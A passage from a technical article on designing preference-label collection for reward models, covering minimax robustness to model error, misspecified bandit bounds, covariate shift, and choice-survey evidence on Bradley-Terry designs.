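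If no line is exactly right, the target is the line with the smallest total squared error over the whole pool. The model error ψᵢ is the difference between the true response and this line at candidate i. These errors sum to zero over the pool and have no linear trend, because otherwise a different line would fit better.

The second step is to limit the total size of the errors by requiring the sum of ψᵢ² to be at most τ²/n. For a given design, the largest total squared prediction error over the pool is then

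(σ²/n) × V + (τ²/n) × B

where V is the variance term and B is the maximum bias, the largest squared bias that model errors with a total square of 1 can cause. B includes the model error itself, which remains even after a perfect fit, so it can't be smaller than 1.

Dividing τ² by n keeps the two terms comparable as the budget grows. If the real error has a fixed size, τ² must therefore grow in proportion to n. A developer who buys ten times as many labels should give bias ten times as much weight relative to variance when choosing a design.

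Wiens works out the case of 40 equally spaced points from −1 to 1. The two-ended design has total variance V = 54 and maximum bias B = 20, and the even spread has V = 80 and B = 1. Dividing V by 40 gives average variances of 1.35 and 2, very close to those for the continuous interval. The two-ended design's variance is about a third lower, but its maximum bias is twenty times as large.

The 20 arises when an adversary who knows the design can choose any model error whose squares sum to 1 over the pool. The adversary makes the error 0.69 at each end and −0.036 at each of the other 38 points. These errors sum to zero and have no linear trend, so the line that best fits the whole pool is unchanged. But the developer has ratings only at the ends, so the fitted line moves up by 0.69 at all 40 points. The squared shift adds up to 19 over the pool, and the model error itself adds 1, for a total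 of 20.

With N candidates, the same calculation gives a total of N/2. The model's intercept extends the error at the two rated points to the whole pool, so the total grows with the number of unrated points. More generally, if the model has an intercept and the developer divides the labels equally among m of the N candidates, B is at least N/m. The even spread avoids this because it averages the errors over the whole pool, where they cancel.

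On the 40-point line, the even spread has the smaller worst case once τ² exceeds about 1.4σ². With σ = 1 and 100 ratings, that is a root-mean-square model error of 0.018 per candidate. The quadratic bend had to reach about 0.037 on the same measure before the even spread did better, so guarding against every shape of error halves the threshold.

The gap is narrower for comparisons because they have no intercept. If the feature differences run from −1 to 1 in the same 40 steps and the judge reports score gaps, the formulas give V = 14 and B = 7 for the two-ended design, and V = 40 and B = 1 for the even spread. Here the two-ended design reduces variance by a larger proportion and risks less bias, but its largest squared bias is still seven times that of the even spread.

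### Are such concentrated errors realistic?

On a continuous range, the worst case becomes infinite. A single point has no length, so the adversary can put an arbitrarily large error there without changing the average squared error over the interval. Wiens proved in *Minimax designs for approximately linear regression* (1992) that any design which puts a positive share of its ratings at isolated points has an infinite maximum loss. Even 1,000 evenly spaced ratings have this problem, because the adversary can put the error at exactly those values of x. Only a design that spreads ratings continuously over the range has a finite maximum loss, but any finite number of ratings must be collected at particular points.

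Taken literally, the theorem rules out every fixed design that a developer could carry out, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Wiens replied in 1992 that the errors behind this result are unrealistic, and that an approximation to a continuous design is still useful against plausible errors. Wolfgang Bischoff later criticised such approximations. Wiens (2024), in *Jittering and Clustering*, concedes that they have become controversial and proposes choosing the design points partly at random, so that an adversary can't know them in advance. Limiting the error at every point, instead of its average square, would also exclude infinite spikes.

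On the 40-point line, the adversary's error at each end is 4.4 times the root-mean-square error over the pool. Errors that large are plausible because the ends are the shortest and longest answers, where a linear rule may well be least accurate. With 2,000 points, the bound of N/2 is 1,000, but reaching it would require an error about 32 times the root mean square at each end, with the same sign at both. A developer could reasonably ignore such a coincidence.

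Random errors, like adversarial ones, can favour the even spread. A short list of features leaves out many qualities of a written answer, such as its tone or a well-chosen example. Suppose these qualities give every candidate on the 40-point line its own random error with variance s², unrelated to length or to the design. When the developer buys thousands of ratings for the two end answers, the rating noise averages out, but the errors of those two answers remain. The fitted line then has a mean squared error of about 0.68s² relative to the underlying trend, however many ratings the developer buys. With the even spread the figure is 0.05s², because the errors of 40 answers largely cancel.

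This kind of error seems more plausible for language-model feedback than either a pure quadratic or an adversarial spike. It is also the risk in the earlier example, where one comparison received half the budget and the model treated a preference for tone as one for accuracy. Labelling more answers reduces this risk, unlike having more judges label the same few.

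## Can the damage from a small model error be bounded?

The worst case in the classical theory is infinite because a limit on the average squared error still allows an enormous error at a single point. Bandit theory usually limits the error at every candidate instead, and its worst-case results are less severe. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees a noisy reward only for the option it tried. In a linear bandit, the learner also assumes that the expected reward is linear in known features, as in a linear reward model.

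Suppose that some linear function of d features is within e of the true response at every candidate in the pool. With a G-optimal design and unlimited labels, every prediction is then within e(1 + √d) of the truth. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) derived this bound from Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem.

### Where the square root comes from

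Write the true response at candidate i as θᵀzᵢ + Δᵢ, where θᵀzᵢ is the close linear function and no Δᵢ is larger than e in size. If the labels have budget shares wᵢ, the model error shifts the least-squares prediction at a candidate z by

Σ wᵢΔᵢ(zᵀM⁻¹zᵢ)

The proof limits this shift in four steps:

1. No Δᵢ is larger than e, so the shift is at most e times the weighted average of |zᵀM⁻¹zᵢ|.
2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, an average of absolute values is never larger than the square root of the average square. The average square here is zᵀM⁻¹MM⁻¹z, which simplifies to v(z), the scaled prediction variance.
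3. For a G-optimal design, v(z) is at most d everywhere in the pool, so the shift is at most e√d.
4. The linear function itself can miss the truth at z by e, which brings the total to e(1 + √d).

The quantity v(z) therefore limits both variance and bias, and a design chosen only to reduce variance also gives some protection against model error.

With a budget of n labels, sampling adds a standard error of at most σ√(d/n). This falls below the bias bound, e√d, once n exceeds σ²/e², whatever the number of features. For comparisons near even odds, σ is about 2 on the log-odds scale, so if e is 0.05, this takes about 1,600 labels.

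The proof is for least squares, where each judge reports a number. For a Bradley-Terry fit, the same steps give a √d term about 1.5 times as large, provided that all true and fitted win probabilities stay between 12% and 88%. The table below uses the simpler least-squares bound, with e = 0.05 log odds:

| Features | Largest possible bias (log odds) | Most lopsided preference that could look like a tie |
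|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.35 | 59% to 41% |
| 300 | 0.92 | 71% to 29% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 84% to 16% |
| 3,072 | 2.8 | 94% to 6% |

Near even odds, an error of 0.05 in log odds changes the predicted probability by only about one percentage point. With 1,000 features, an error that small could still make the fitted model reverse a preference that more than 80% of judges share. Real reward models probably make larger errors on many comparisons.

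A developer who only wants the best answer is safe from a small model error if that answer leads by enough. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* that the problem is efficiently learnable only when the error is below roughly the gap between the best and second-best options divided by √d, where d is the number of features. For e = 0.05 and 1,000 features, the best answer would have to lead by about 1.6 points, ignoring logarithmic factors, but good answers to the same prompt are often much closer than that.

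*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) relaxes the assumption by allowing larger model errors for options further below the best one. The model's scores for gibberish can then be far off, as long as its scores for the best and near-best options are accurate.

### Can a better method avoid the factor?

In general, no method can bound the damage from a small model error unless it examines a large share of the pool of answers. Lattimore and colleagues prove this by adapting an earlier argument from Du and colleagues, in which the pool contains one good answer and a great many worthless ones.

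Suppose the good answer is worth δ and all the others are worth 0. In a high-dimensional space, a huge number of feature vectors can be almost perpendicular to each other. If the weights point along the good answer's features, the linear function gives that answer a score of δ and every other answer a score within e of zero. A linear model can therefore be accurate to within e whichever answer is the good one. Checking a worthless answer returns exactly 0, which doesn't help the learner decide where to look next, so it has to check about half the pool on average.

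To guarantee an answer within δ of the best, the learner must check at least ½exp((d − 1)e²/(8δ²)) answers in the worst case, even if the labels have no noise. With 1,000 features and e = 0.05, this gives:

| Guaranteed loss below | Answers to check, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 trillion |
| 0.15 | 530,000 |
| 0.20 | 1,200 |
| 0.25 | 74 |

For the positive result, Lattimore and colleagues use a nearly optimal design that needs at most 4d log log d + 16 different candidates, or about 7,700 here. Its largest v(z) can be 2d instead of d, so it guarantees a loss of at most 2e(1 + √(2d)), or 4.6. The achievable loss grows with d at the same rate in both results, but their constants leave a wide gap between the two bounds. The table does not rule out a method that checks a few thousand answers and loses only 0.3.

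The hard case is easy to construct, because feature vectors that point in random directions have a good chance of producing it. The embeddings of real answers are probably further from this case, since answers to the same prompt share much of their content. A developer can check this before buying any labels, because the weighted average in step 1 of the proof depends only on the features and the design. Its largest value over the pool is the design's true worst-case amplification. If that value is 5 when √d is 32, the bound falls from 33e to 6e.

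This kind of number is called a Lebesgue constant in approximation theory. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that it can grow only logarithmically for some models built from waves of increasing frequency. The condition behind this result does not automatically hold even for several standard smooth models on a bounded range, and there is no obvious reason to expect language-model embeddings to satisfy it.

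They also point out that a more complex model can do worse even with infinite data. Adding features usually reduces e but also increases √d. Going from 100 features to 1,000 multiplies 1 + √d by about three, so the guarantee improves only if the extra features cut the largest error to less than about a third of its previous size.

The number of different candidates also matters. *Sampling projections in the uniform norm* (Krieg, Pozharska and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a model with d weights, least squares on 2d well-chosen points always achieves an amplification of order √d. With exactly d points, the amplification must grow in proportion to d for some sets of features. A design that labels only d candidates can therefore be far more fragile than one that labels 2d.

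The damage may also be easier to bound when the reward is sparse, meaning that only s of the d features affect it. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) gives an algorithm whose loss is a constant multiple of e, with no factor of √d. The number of queries it needs grows roughly as (d/e)ˢ. With 1,000 features, only two of them relevant, and e = 0.05, that is hundreds of millions of queries, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest for feedback budgets.

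### An error limit at every point, or on average?

The √d bound doesn't contradict the infinite worst case, because the bound assumes a limit on the error at every candidate, while the worst case limits only the root-mean-square error. If the root-mean-square error over N candidates is 0.05, the error at one of them can be as large as 0.05√N, or about 2.2 for a pool of 2,000.

The choice can change which design looks safer. Suppose a straight line is fitted to ratings between −1 and 1, and the model error is at most e everywhere. With half the ratings at each end, the worst prediction error is 2e. With an even spread, it is about 2.7e, because errors near one end of the range tilt the line. By this measure, the two-ended design is slightly more robust.

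The even spread is still better if the developer cares about the average squared error over the interval, which never exceeds e² for the even spread but can reach 4e² for the two-ended design. Lattimore and colleagues note the same contrast between bandits and ordinary supervised learning. In supervised learning, if the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the average squared error is of order d/n + e², so d does not multiply the model error. The factor of √d appears when the guarantee must hold for every candidate, including the one that the model overrates most.

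Average error is a fair measure of a reward model if the developer uses the model to rank typical answers. But reinforcement learning favors answers that the model scores highly, including those it overrates most, so errors at individual points matter more in that case.

A small limit on the error at every point seems implausible for written answers. A fixed list of features can miss sarcasm, or a single wrong digit that ruins a calculation. The error is probably modest on most comparisons and large on a few. If e has to cover those few, the bound becomes too loose to use. A limit on the average error describes this pattern better, but it doesn't specify which comparisons have the large errors.

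To find out which limit holds, a developer would have to measure the errors directly, which is expensive. For a comparison with near-even odds, measuring the log odds to a standard error of 0.05 takes about 1,600 labels. Doing this for 300 randomly chosen comparisons would take 480,000 labels, which at a dollar each would use up nearly all of a $500,000 contract. Even if none of the 300 had a large error, up to about 1% of the comparisons in the pool could still have one.

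The average squared error is much easier to estimate. If two judges independently label each comparison in a random sample, the product of their deviations from the predicted probability estimates the squared error, and the label noise averages out over the sample. So a developer can realistically learn the average error but not the largest error, which the √d bound requires.

### One badly mispredicted option

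Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, consider any algorithm that achieves the optimal rate when rewards are linear. They prove that a large change to the reward of just one option can make such an algorithm lose a fixed amount on every round.

The proof relies on the fact that an optimal algorithm tries inferior options only about √T times over T rounds. If there are about √T such options, at least one of them gets only a handful of trials. With a million rounds and a thousand options, that is roughly one trial each, ignoring constants. If the reward of a rarely tried option is raised until it is the best, the algorithm has almost no data on it, so it behaves much as before and keeps choosing something worse.

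This is consistent with the √d bound, because e must cover the changed option and is therefore large. But the average error across a thousand options would be tiny, so the model would look excellent by that measure.

A feedback design is less vulnerable to model error than a bandit algorithm in one respect, because it does not have to earn rewards while it learns. It can still miss an exceptional answer that it leaves unlabelled. Spreading the labels over more answers could help the developer notice the mismatch, but it would not fix that answer's score, because a linear model cannot set one answer's score independently of the others.

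Ghosh and colleagues propose testing for linearity first and ignoring the features if the test fails. This works when errors are widespread, but a test on a few options will usually miss a single option that doesn't fit the linear model. Ignoring the features also means learning about every option separately, which is impractical when the options are all the answers a language model could write.

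### When the reward is used on different answers

The √d bound also requires the design to cover the candidates where the developer will use the reward. Lattimore and colleagues show how much a small error can grow otherwise, using an example with two features whose true weights are 0.5 and −0.5. At first the learner sees only options with tiny features, (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05), whose linear rewards are 0.025 and −0.025. A model error of 0.05 turns these into −0.025 and 0.025. The fitted weights then converge on −0.5 and 0.5, which have the wrong signs.

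Next, the learner chooses between an option with features (2, 1) and one worth nothing. The first is worth 0.5, but the fitted model gives it −0.5, so the learner turns it down every time. The model's error was 0.05 on the training data and is 1 here. The same could happen to a developer who buys only comparisons between nearly identical answers and then uses the reward model to compare very different ones.

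Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, measure this kind of mismatch by the density ratio C, the largest factor by which any input is more common in the target distribution than in the training data. They find that even with infinite data, least squares can have an average squared error of Ce² on the target distribution when the model contains a function with an error of only e².

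Their construction needs only two candidate functions. Let e be 0.05 and C be 100. The first function is wrong by 0.05 everywhere. The second is right on 99% of the training data and wrong by 0.5 on the other 1%. Both have an average squared error of 0.0025 on the training data, and a tiny adjustment makes the second fit slightly better, so least squares selects it. If the target distribution consists entirely of that 1%, the second function's squared error is 0.25, which is 100 times the first's.

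The worst case can't exceed Ce² either. The best fit has a squared error of at most e² on the training data, and moving to the target distribution multiplies this by at most C. For comparison, a G-optimal design guarantees a squared error of at most e²(1 + √d)² for any target distribution within the pool, which is 1,064e² with 1,000 features. If a developer labels the pool evenly and uses the reward on a broad tenth of it, C is 10 and the limit is 10e². Labelling evenly has a far better guarantee against bias when the target is broad, although its variance may be higher. The optimal design has the better guarantee only when the target is concentrated on a very small part of the pool.

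Neither guarantee covers answers from outside the pool, which a language model may well produce as it trains towards higher scores. If an answer's features point in the same direction as a pool answer's but are twice as large, v(z) is four times as large and the limit on the shift doubles. This holds only if the linear function is still accurate to within e for that answer; otherwise there is no limit on the shift.

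Amortila and colleagues also propose a remedy, disagreement-based regression, which changes how the developer fits the reward and does not require knowing the target distribution. The method compares each pair of candidate functions, but only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least 3e. For each function, it finds the largest amount by which that function's error exceeds another candidate's, and it selects the function for which this amount is smallest. In the example, the two functions differ by only 0.05 on 99% of the training data, so the method ignores those inputs. On the remaining 1% they differ by at least 0.45, and the first function clearly fits better there, so the method selects it.

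With enough labels, this method's squared error on the target distribution is at most 17e², regardless of the density ratio. This guarantee is better than the one for least squares only when C exceeds 17. The density ratio still multiplies the sampling error, so the training data must include every kind of input found in the target distribution. An optimal design that leaves part of the target unlabelled violates this condition.

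The method is not ready for use on reward models. The proof covers a finite list of candidate functions, and Amortila and colleagues say the search does not appear to be computationally tractable. The guarantee also requires the model error to be bounded at every point. If the error is small only on average over the training data, no method that must return one of the model's own functions can avoid the amplification.

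## What if people do not choose as the design expected?

A developer can buy the wrong comparisons even if the reward is linear, because a locally optimal design depends on a guess at the weights. A wrong guess mostly means the developer needs more labels. If judges answer differently when the questions get harder, the problem is more serious, because this can also bias the fitted reward.

### The cost of a wrong first guess

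In the earlier example with a single feature of weight θ, the most informative feature gap was about 2.4/θ. A developer who guesses that the weight is θ₀ buys pairs with a gap of 2.4/θ₀. If the true weight is k times the guess, the log odds for those pairs are 2.4k instead of 2.4. The design's efficiency is the information it provides divided by the information from the best pair for the true weight:

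efficiency = k² × s(2.4k) / s(2.4)

Here s(u) is the label variance p(1 − p) at log odds u. An efficiency of 50% means the developer needs twice as many labels for the same precision.

| True weight, relative to the guess | Better answer wins | Efficiency | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 69% | 31% | 3.2 times as many |
| Half | 77% | 58% | 1.7 times |
| Equal | 92% | 100% | The minimum |
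| Twice | 99.2% | 42% | 2.4 times |
| Three times | 99.93% | 9% | 11 times |

Overestimating the strength of people's preferences is safer than underestimating it. If the design overestimates it, the gaps within pairs are too small, but information falls only in proportion to the square of the gap. An underestimate produces pairs in which most people choose the same option, and the variance of the labels falls exponentially as the log odds grow.

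The efficiency formula also assumes a large number of labels. If the true weight is three times the guess, the worse answer wins only about once in 1,300 labels. A developer who buys 1,000 labels then has a 47% chance of never seeing the worse answer win. In that case, the weight that makes the labels most probable is infinite, so the developer can conclude only that the true weight is large.

With several answers, a wrong guess about their order matters too. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, worked out which pairs are optimal when every answer has its own free score. If there are four answers with equal scores, the best design spreads the labels evenly over all six pairs. If the scores are instead equally spaced and at least 1.06 apart, their formulas give a design that splits all the labels evenly among the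 three pairs with neighbouring scores.

Suppose the true gap between neighbouring scores is 2 points. The three-pair design is fully efficient if the developer guesses the order correctly, but 30% efficient if the developer swaps the middle two answers. The even spread is 61% efficient in both cases.

The three-pair design also cannot show the developer that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Four scores have only three independent differences, so the model can fit any three win rates in this chain exactly, even if the judges' preferences formed a cycle.

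### What choice surveys found

Researchers in transport, marketing and environmental economics have dealt with this problem for about thirty years. They run choice surveys, which ask people to choose between hypothetical options such as a fast, expensive journey and a slow, cheap one. They usually analyze the answers with a logit model, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry model with features.

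When the guess is right, the gains can be large. *D-efficient or deficient?* (Walker, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reviews a 2009 comparison by Bliemer, Rose and Hensher in which two conventional designs had 2.1 and 7.4 times the error of an efficient one. The conventional designs were orthogonal, meaning the features vary independently of each other across the survey.

Walker and colleagues then simulated what happens when the guess is wrong. Their simulated travellers chose between two journeys that differed in time and cost, and the only unknown was the value of time, or how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. They built ten designs of 200 questions each, using $20 an hour for most of the designs that needed a guess. They tested the single-stage designs on travellers whose true value of time ranged from $0 to $100 an hour, simulating 400 answers 100 times for each value.

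The design optimised for a value of $20 an hour did best when the true value was between $10 and $30, but only by a small margin. Below $5 and above $40 it was the least efficient of the main designs, and above $50 its errors grew rapidly. Its questions offered nearly balanced choices to a traveller who values an hour at $20, but one who values it at $60 chooses the faster journey in nearly all of them, so the answers reveal little about the exact value.

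Random and orthogonal designs held up until about $80. The best overall performer was an orthogonal design from which Walker and colleagues had removed every question whose answer was obvious because one journey was both faster and cheaper. Removing these questions requires knowing only that people dislike delay and expense, not how much they dislike them. The equivalent for language models would be to drop pairs in which one answer is better on every feature the developer measures.

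They conclude that researchers should use efficient designs only when they have excellent prior information. This may be too strong for language-model feedback. In their simulation, a one-dollar difference changes the log odds by one, so a few dollars make a choice almost certain. Human judgements of written answers are usually much noisier, which makes extremely lopsided pairs rarer and a wrong guess less harmful.

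Their more realistic test gave a less clear result. It used a survey design for commuters in Copenhagen, with four main weights and 16,200 simulated choices. Some standard errors tripled as the true penalties for arriving early or late moved away from the guess, but a random design performed similarly in those cases. The efficient design was clearly worse mainly when the guesses about travel time or cost were too low.

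Ferrini and Scarpa (2005), in *Experimental Designs for Environmental Valuation with Choice-Experiments*, tested a different mistake, a wrong model of how people choose. Their simulated people chose between two programmes to improve the rural landscape and the option of doing nothing. They compared four designs on 550 simulated samples of each size. When the assumed model was right, these were the average errors in the estimated value of a major programme for mountain land:

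| Design | 100 observations | 500 observations |
|---|---|---|
| No guess needed | 19% | 12% |
| Optimal at a single guess | 20% | 9% |
| Averaged over a vague range of guesses | 22% | 10% |
| Averaged over guesses from a pilot survey | 18% | 8% |

The choice of design hardly mattered with 100 observations, but with 500, the design informed by a pilot had a third less error than the design that needed no guess.

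Ferrini and Scarpa then simulated people who treated "do nothing" differently from the two programmes and whose unexplained tastes for the programmes were correlated. The designs were still based on the ordinary logit model, but the final analysis used the correct one. The ranking reversed. The design without a guess was the most accurate, and the designs built on more information had larger errors. In the journal version, *Designs with a priori information for nonmarket valuation with choice experiments* (2007), they again suggest that practitioners who lack good information might be better off with the simpler design.

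The exact errors may not be fully reliable. Even when the model was right, the simplest design's estimates averaged about 21.4 instead of the true 19.35, and this gap did not shrink as observations increased from 100 to 500. Estimates from a correct model should converge on the true value, so something other than sampling noise may have affected that design's results.

### Do efficient questions get worse answers?

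In these simulations, people follow the same rule for every question. Real people might not, and optimal designs tend to select difficult questions. In theory, a comparison is very informative if the two answers differ greatly in several features but have similar total scores. For example, one answer might be much more accurate and the other much clearer, so the judge has to weigh one large advantage against another.

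For *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008) ran 44 choice experiments on two kinds of product, varying the number of features and how far the options differed. People answered less consistently as the statistical efficiency of the design rose, whatever the number of features. The effect remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences in taste.

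Liu and colleagues gave each judge a reliability β. The same parameter can describe this effect if it instead gets smaller as questions get harder. When a judge is about equally likely to choose either option, the information in a label is proportional to β². So if an efficient design should need half as many labels as a simpler one, it loses that advantage once β is 29% lower than under the simpler design.

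If β falls equally for all questions, every fitted weight shrinks by the same factor and the ranking of answers does not change. If it falls for only some questions, the fitted reward is biased. Suppose judges care equally about one unit of length and one unit of accuracy, so both true weights are 1. They can compare lengths at a glance, with β = 1, but accuracy requires checking facts, which lowers β to 0.5. If the developer buys comparisons that isolate each feature, the fitted weights converge on 1 for length and 0.5 for accuracy. The reward model then gives one extra unit of length the same score as two extra units of accuracy, and collecting more labels does not correct this.

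Some people may also stop weighing the options and use a shortcut. In a survey about end-of-life care, 525 people answered eight questions from a highly efficient design and four from a less efficient one. On the efficient questions, 60% always chose by a single feature, usually by picking the cheapest plan. A third of these people broke their rule at least once on the less efficient questions. The efficient questions also used only the best and worst level of each feature, so the extreme options, rather than efficiency itself, may have encouraged the shortcut. Jonker et al. list other likely drawbacks of efficient designs, including fatigue and a higher risk that people abandon the survey.

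For a judge labeling data for a reward model, the equivalent shortcut would be to pick the longer answer whenever the choice is hard. A judge who does this produces very consistent labels, so the developer would fit a large weight on length with a small standard error and could easily mistake the shortcut for a strong preference.

Other studies are more favourable to efficient designs. *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments* (Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues, 2016) reviews an experiment by Viney, Savage and Louviere that compared three designs, one of which paired options that people should like equally. People answered more randomly under that design, but the underlying weights did not differ. In a survey on air travel by Bliemer and Rose, efficient designs gave smaller standard errors than an orthogonal one with real respondents, so any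 loss of consistency was too small to cancel the gain in precision. However, Walker and colleagues note that the estimated weights also differed between those designs, so the smaller standard errors do not show which design's estimates were closer to the truth.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their own test with surveys on carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizza. Each survey had 32 or 33 designs, with about 50 Australians per design. For each person, they checked whether any set of weights could reproduce every choice. This was more often possible when the options in a question differed more. The logit model predicts the same pattern, because large differences make choices less random. After they allowed for how often random answers would pass the check, the differences between the main types of design were no longer significant. The test therefore gives only weak evidence that the type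 of design changes how people choose.

These studies suggest that a loss of consistency is fairly likely, but they don't establish how often it outweighs the gain in efficiency. Choosing a journey or a pizza takes less work than checking two long answers from a language model, so the effect could be larger for AI feedback.

### How noisy are close calls between AI answers?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, only one of which drew on stored information about them. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the clear preferences to train and test their reward model.

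The two rates come from only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the gap of 15 percentage points could easily have arisen by chance. The low rates still give an idea of how often people choose their favourite. If a person's two answers are independent draws with the same probability, 74% agreement means choosing the favourite about 85% of the time, and 59% means about 71%. These figures are rough because people could also answer "about the same", which counted as disagreement.

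Agreement between different people can be even lower. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed on only 56% of pairs. An AI judge's choices had a correlation of 0.49 with human preferences overall, and 0.66 for pairs whose arguments differed more in quality.

The Bradley-Terry model also predicts more disagreement when scores are close, so none of this shows that the model is wrong. To show that hard questions lower β, researchers would have to find more disagreement than the model predicts from the score gap. They could look for it by comparing two sets of pairs with the same gap, only one of which requires difficult trade-offs.

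If β does fall for close calls, near ties take even more labels to settle. Halving β roughly quadruples the number of labels that Zhao and Jun's greedy rule requires to order such a pair, which strengthens the case for skipping the closest pairs.

Some evidence from training also suggests that clear differences are useful. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) scored prompts by how much the predicted win probability varied between pairs of answers. A prompt scores highly if many of its pairs are lopsided. Language models trained with DPO on the top 10% of prompts did better on benchmarks than models trained on the full dataset. Guo and colleagues attribute this to larger training updates, not to more reliable judges, so the result isn't evidence of how human errors vary with difficulty.

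Errors that are equally common on all questions do much less harm to a ranking. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of simulated judgements with coin flips, which had little effect on the accuracy of the ranking at a moderate noise level. Coin flips pull every win rate towards 50% without favouring either item.

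The sizes of the score gaps are less robust. If 30% of choices are coin flips, a pair that should have log odds of 2.4 appears to have 1.3, and one that should have 4.8 appears to have only 1.7. Even random errors can therefore bias the weights if the design uses easier pairs for one feature than for another. For example, if the developer measures length with very lopsided pairs and accuracy with closer ones, the fitted reward will understate the importance of length relative to accuracy.

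### Designing for a range of guesses

The simplest remedy for a wrong first guess is to plan for several guesses at once. In a Bayesian design, the developer states a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights. The developer then chooses the comparisons that perform best on average under that prior. In practice, as Ferrini and Scarpa describe, a computer draws many sets of weights from the prior, computes the error criterion for each and averages the results.

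In the one-feature example, suppose the true weight is equally likely to be half the guess, equal to it or twice as large. If the developer uses only one gap size and chooses it to maximise the average log information, the best gap is 2.04/θ₀ instead of 2.4/θ₀. This change lowers efficiency from 58% to 46% if the true weight is half the guess and from 100% to 96% if the guess is correct, but raises it from 42% to 62% if the true weight is twice the guess.

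A maximin-efficient design instead makes the lowest efficiency over a stated range as high as possible. If the true weight could be anywhere from a third of the guess to three times as large, no single gap can guarantee more than 22%. Mixing gaps works much better. The table compares the original design with one that spends 44% of the labels on pairs with a gap of 1/θ₀ and the rest on pairs with a gap of 4/θ₀:

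| True weight, relative to the guess | One gap | Two gaps |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 31% | 40% |
| Half | 58% | 60% |
| Equal | 100% | 56% |
| Twice | 42% | 44% |
| Three times | 9% | 40% |

The small gap remains informative if preferences are strong, and the large gap remains informative if they are weak. The mixed design never falls below 40% in this range, but if the developer's guess was right, it needs 1.8 times as many labels as the original design.

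Both remedies depend on how wide the range is. Walker and colleagues tested two Bayesian designs whose priors had a mean of $20 an hour. With a standard deviation of $6, errors began to grow rapidly at about $50, much as they did for the design with a single guess. With a standard deviation of $12, this happened at about $80. The narrow prior therefore added little protection, and the wide one extended the safe range only to about that of a random design.

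Another option is to start with a pilot, which needs few labels when there is only one weight to estimate. Fifty labels at the best gap give a standard error of about 21% of the weight, and a design based on a guess that is off by 20% is still about 94% efficient. With many weights, a small pilot can do harm, as it did when Mukherjee and colleagues estimated 36 weights from only 100 labels.

Walker and colleagues also found that running a pilot was not reliably better than using a one-stage design that assumed no preferences. They used 50 or 200 of 1,000 simulated answers to estimate the value of time, then designed the rest of the survey around that estimate. This did better than the one-stage design when the value of time was extreme but worse when it was moderate, especially if the one-stage design left out questions with obvious answers. A Bayesian second stage, which used the pilot's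 standard error as well as its estimate, reduced the errors but still did worse than the one-stage design at moderate values.

A developer can also update the guess throughout data collection, as Shen and colleagues do after each batch. In an earlier simulation by Bliemer and Rose, which Walker and colleagues review, repeated updating did as well as a design based on the true weights. Updating complicates data collection, however, and early mistakes can direct later labels to the wrong pairs. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that their estimates still converge on the true scores if the algorithm chooses some pairs at random, so that it never stops checking any pair. The proof assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model.

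All of these methods allow for uncertainty about θ but keep the model of choice fixed, so they do not protect against β varying with the question or judges using shortcuts. Averaging over guesses may even make such errors worse, since Ferrini and Scarpa's pilot-informed design went from best to worst when people chose in an unexpected way. Rose, Scarpa and Bliemer (2008), in *Incorporating model uncertainty into the generation of efficient stated choice experiments*, propose also averaging over several models of choice. This helps only if one of the models is close to how people choose, and it does not address features missing from the reward. Missing features require designs that protect against model error.

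## How far does the choice of pairs decide what a wrong model learns?

A misspecified Bradley-Terry fit converges on the scores that best match the pairs the developer bought. The best match is the set of scores whose predictions are closest to the data in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If judges prefer A to B with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence for that pair is

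p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that fitting the model minimises the average divergence over the pairs, with each pair weighted by its share of the labels. A pair with half the labels counts fifty times as much as a pair with 1%, and a pair with no labels doesn't count at all, however badly the model predicts it.

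In a simulation, they also trained the same kind of reward model on two sets of labels. One set followed the Bradley-Terry model. They altered the other so that no scores could match it, while keeping the closest scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached those closest scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with the second.

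### Three answers and four ways to buy the pairs

Suppose judges prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but A to C only 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so two steps at 9 to 1 imply odds of 81 to 1 for A over C. The judges' actual odds are 1.5 to 1. This table shows what the model learns from unlimited labels, split evenly among the pairs in the first column:

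| Pairs bought | Fitted ranking | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B and B-C | A, B, C | 90% | 90% | 98.8% |
| A-C and B-C | B, A, C | 14% | 90% | 60% |
| A-B and A-C | A, C, B | 90% | 14% | 60% |
| All three | A, B, C | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| Judges' real choices | A, B, C | 90% | 90% | 60% |

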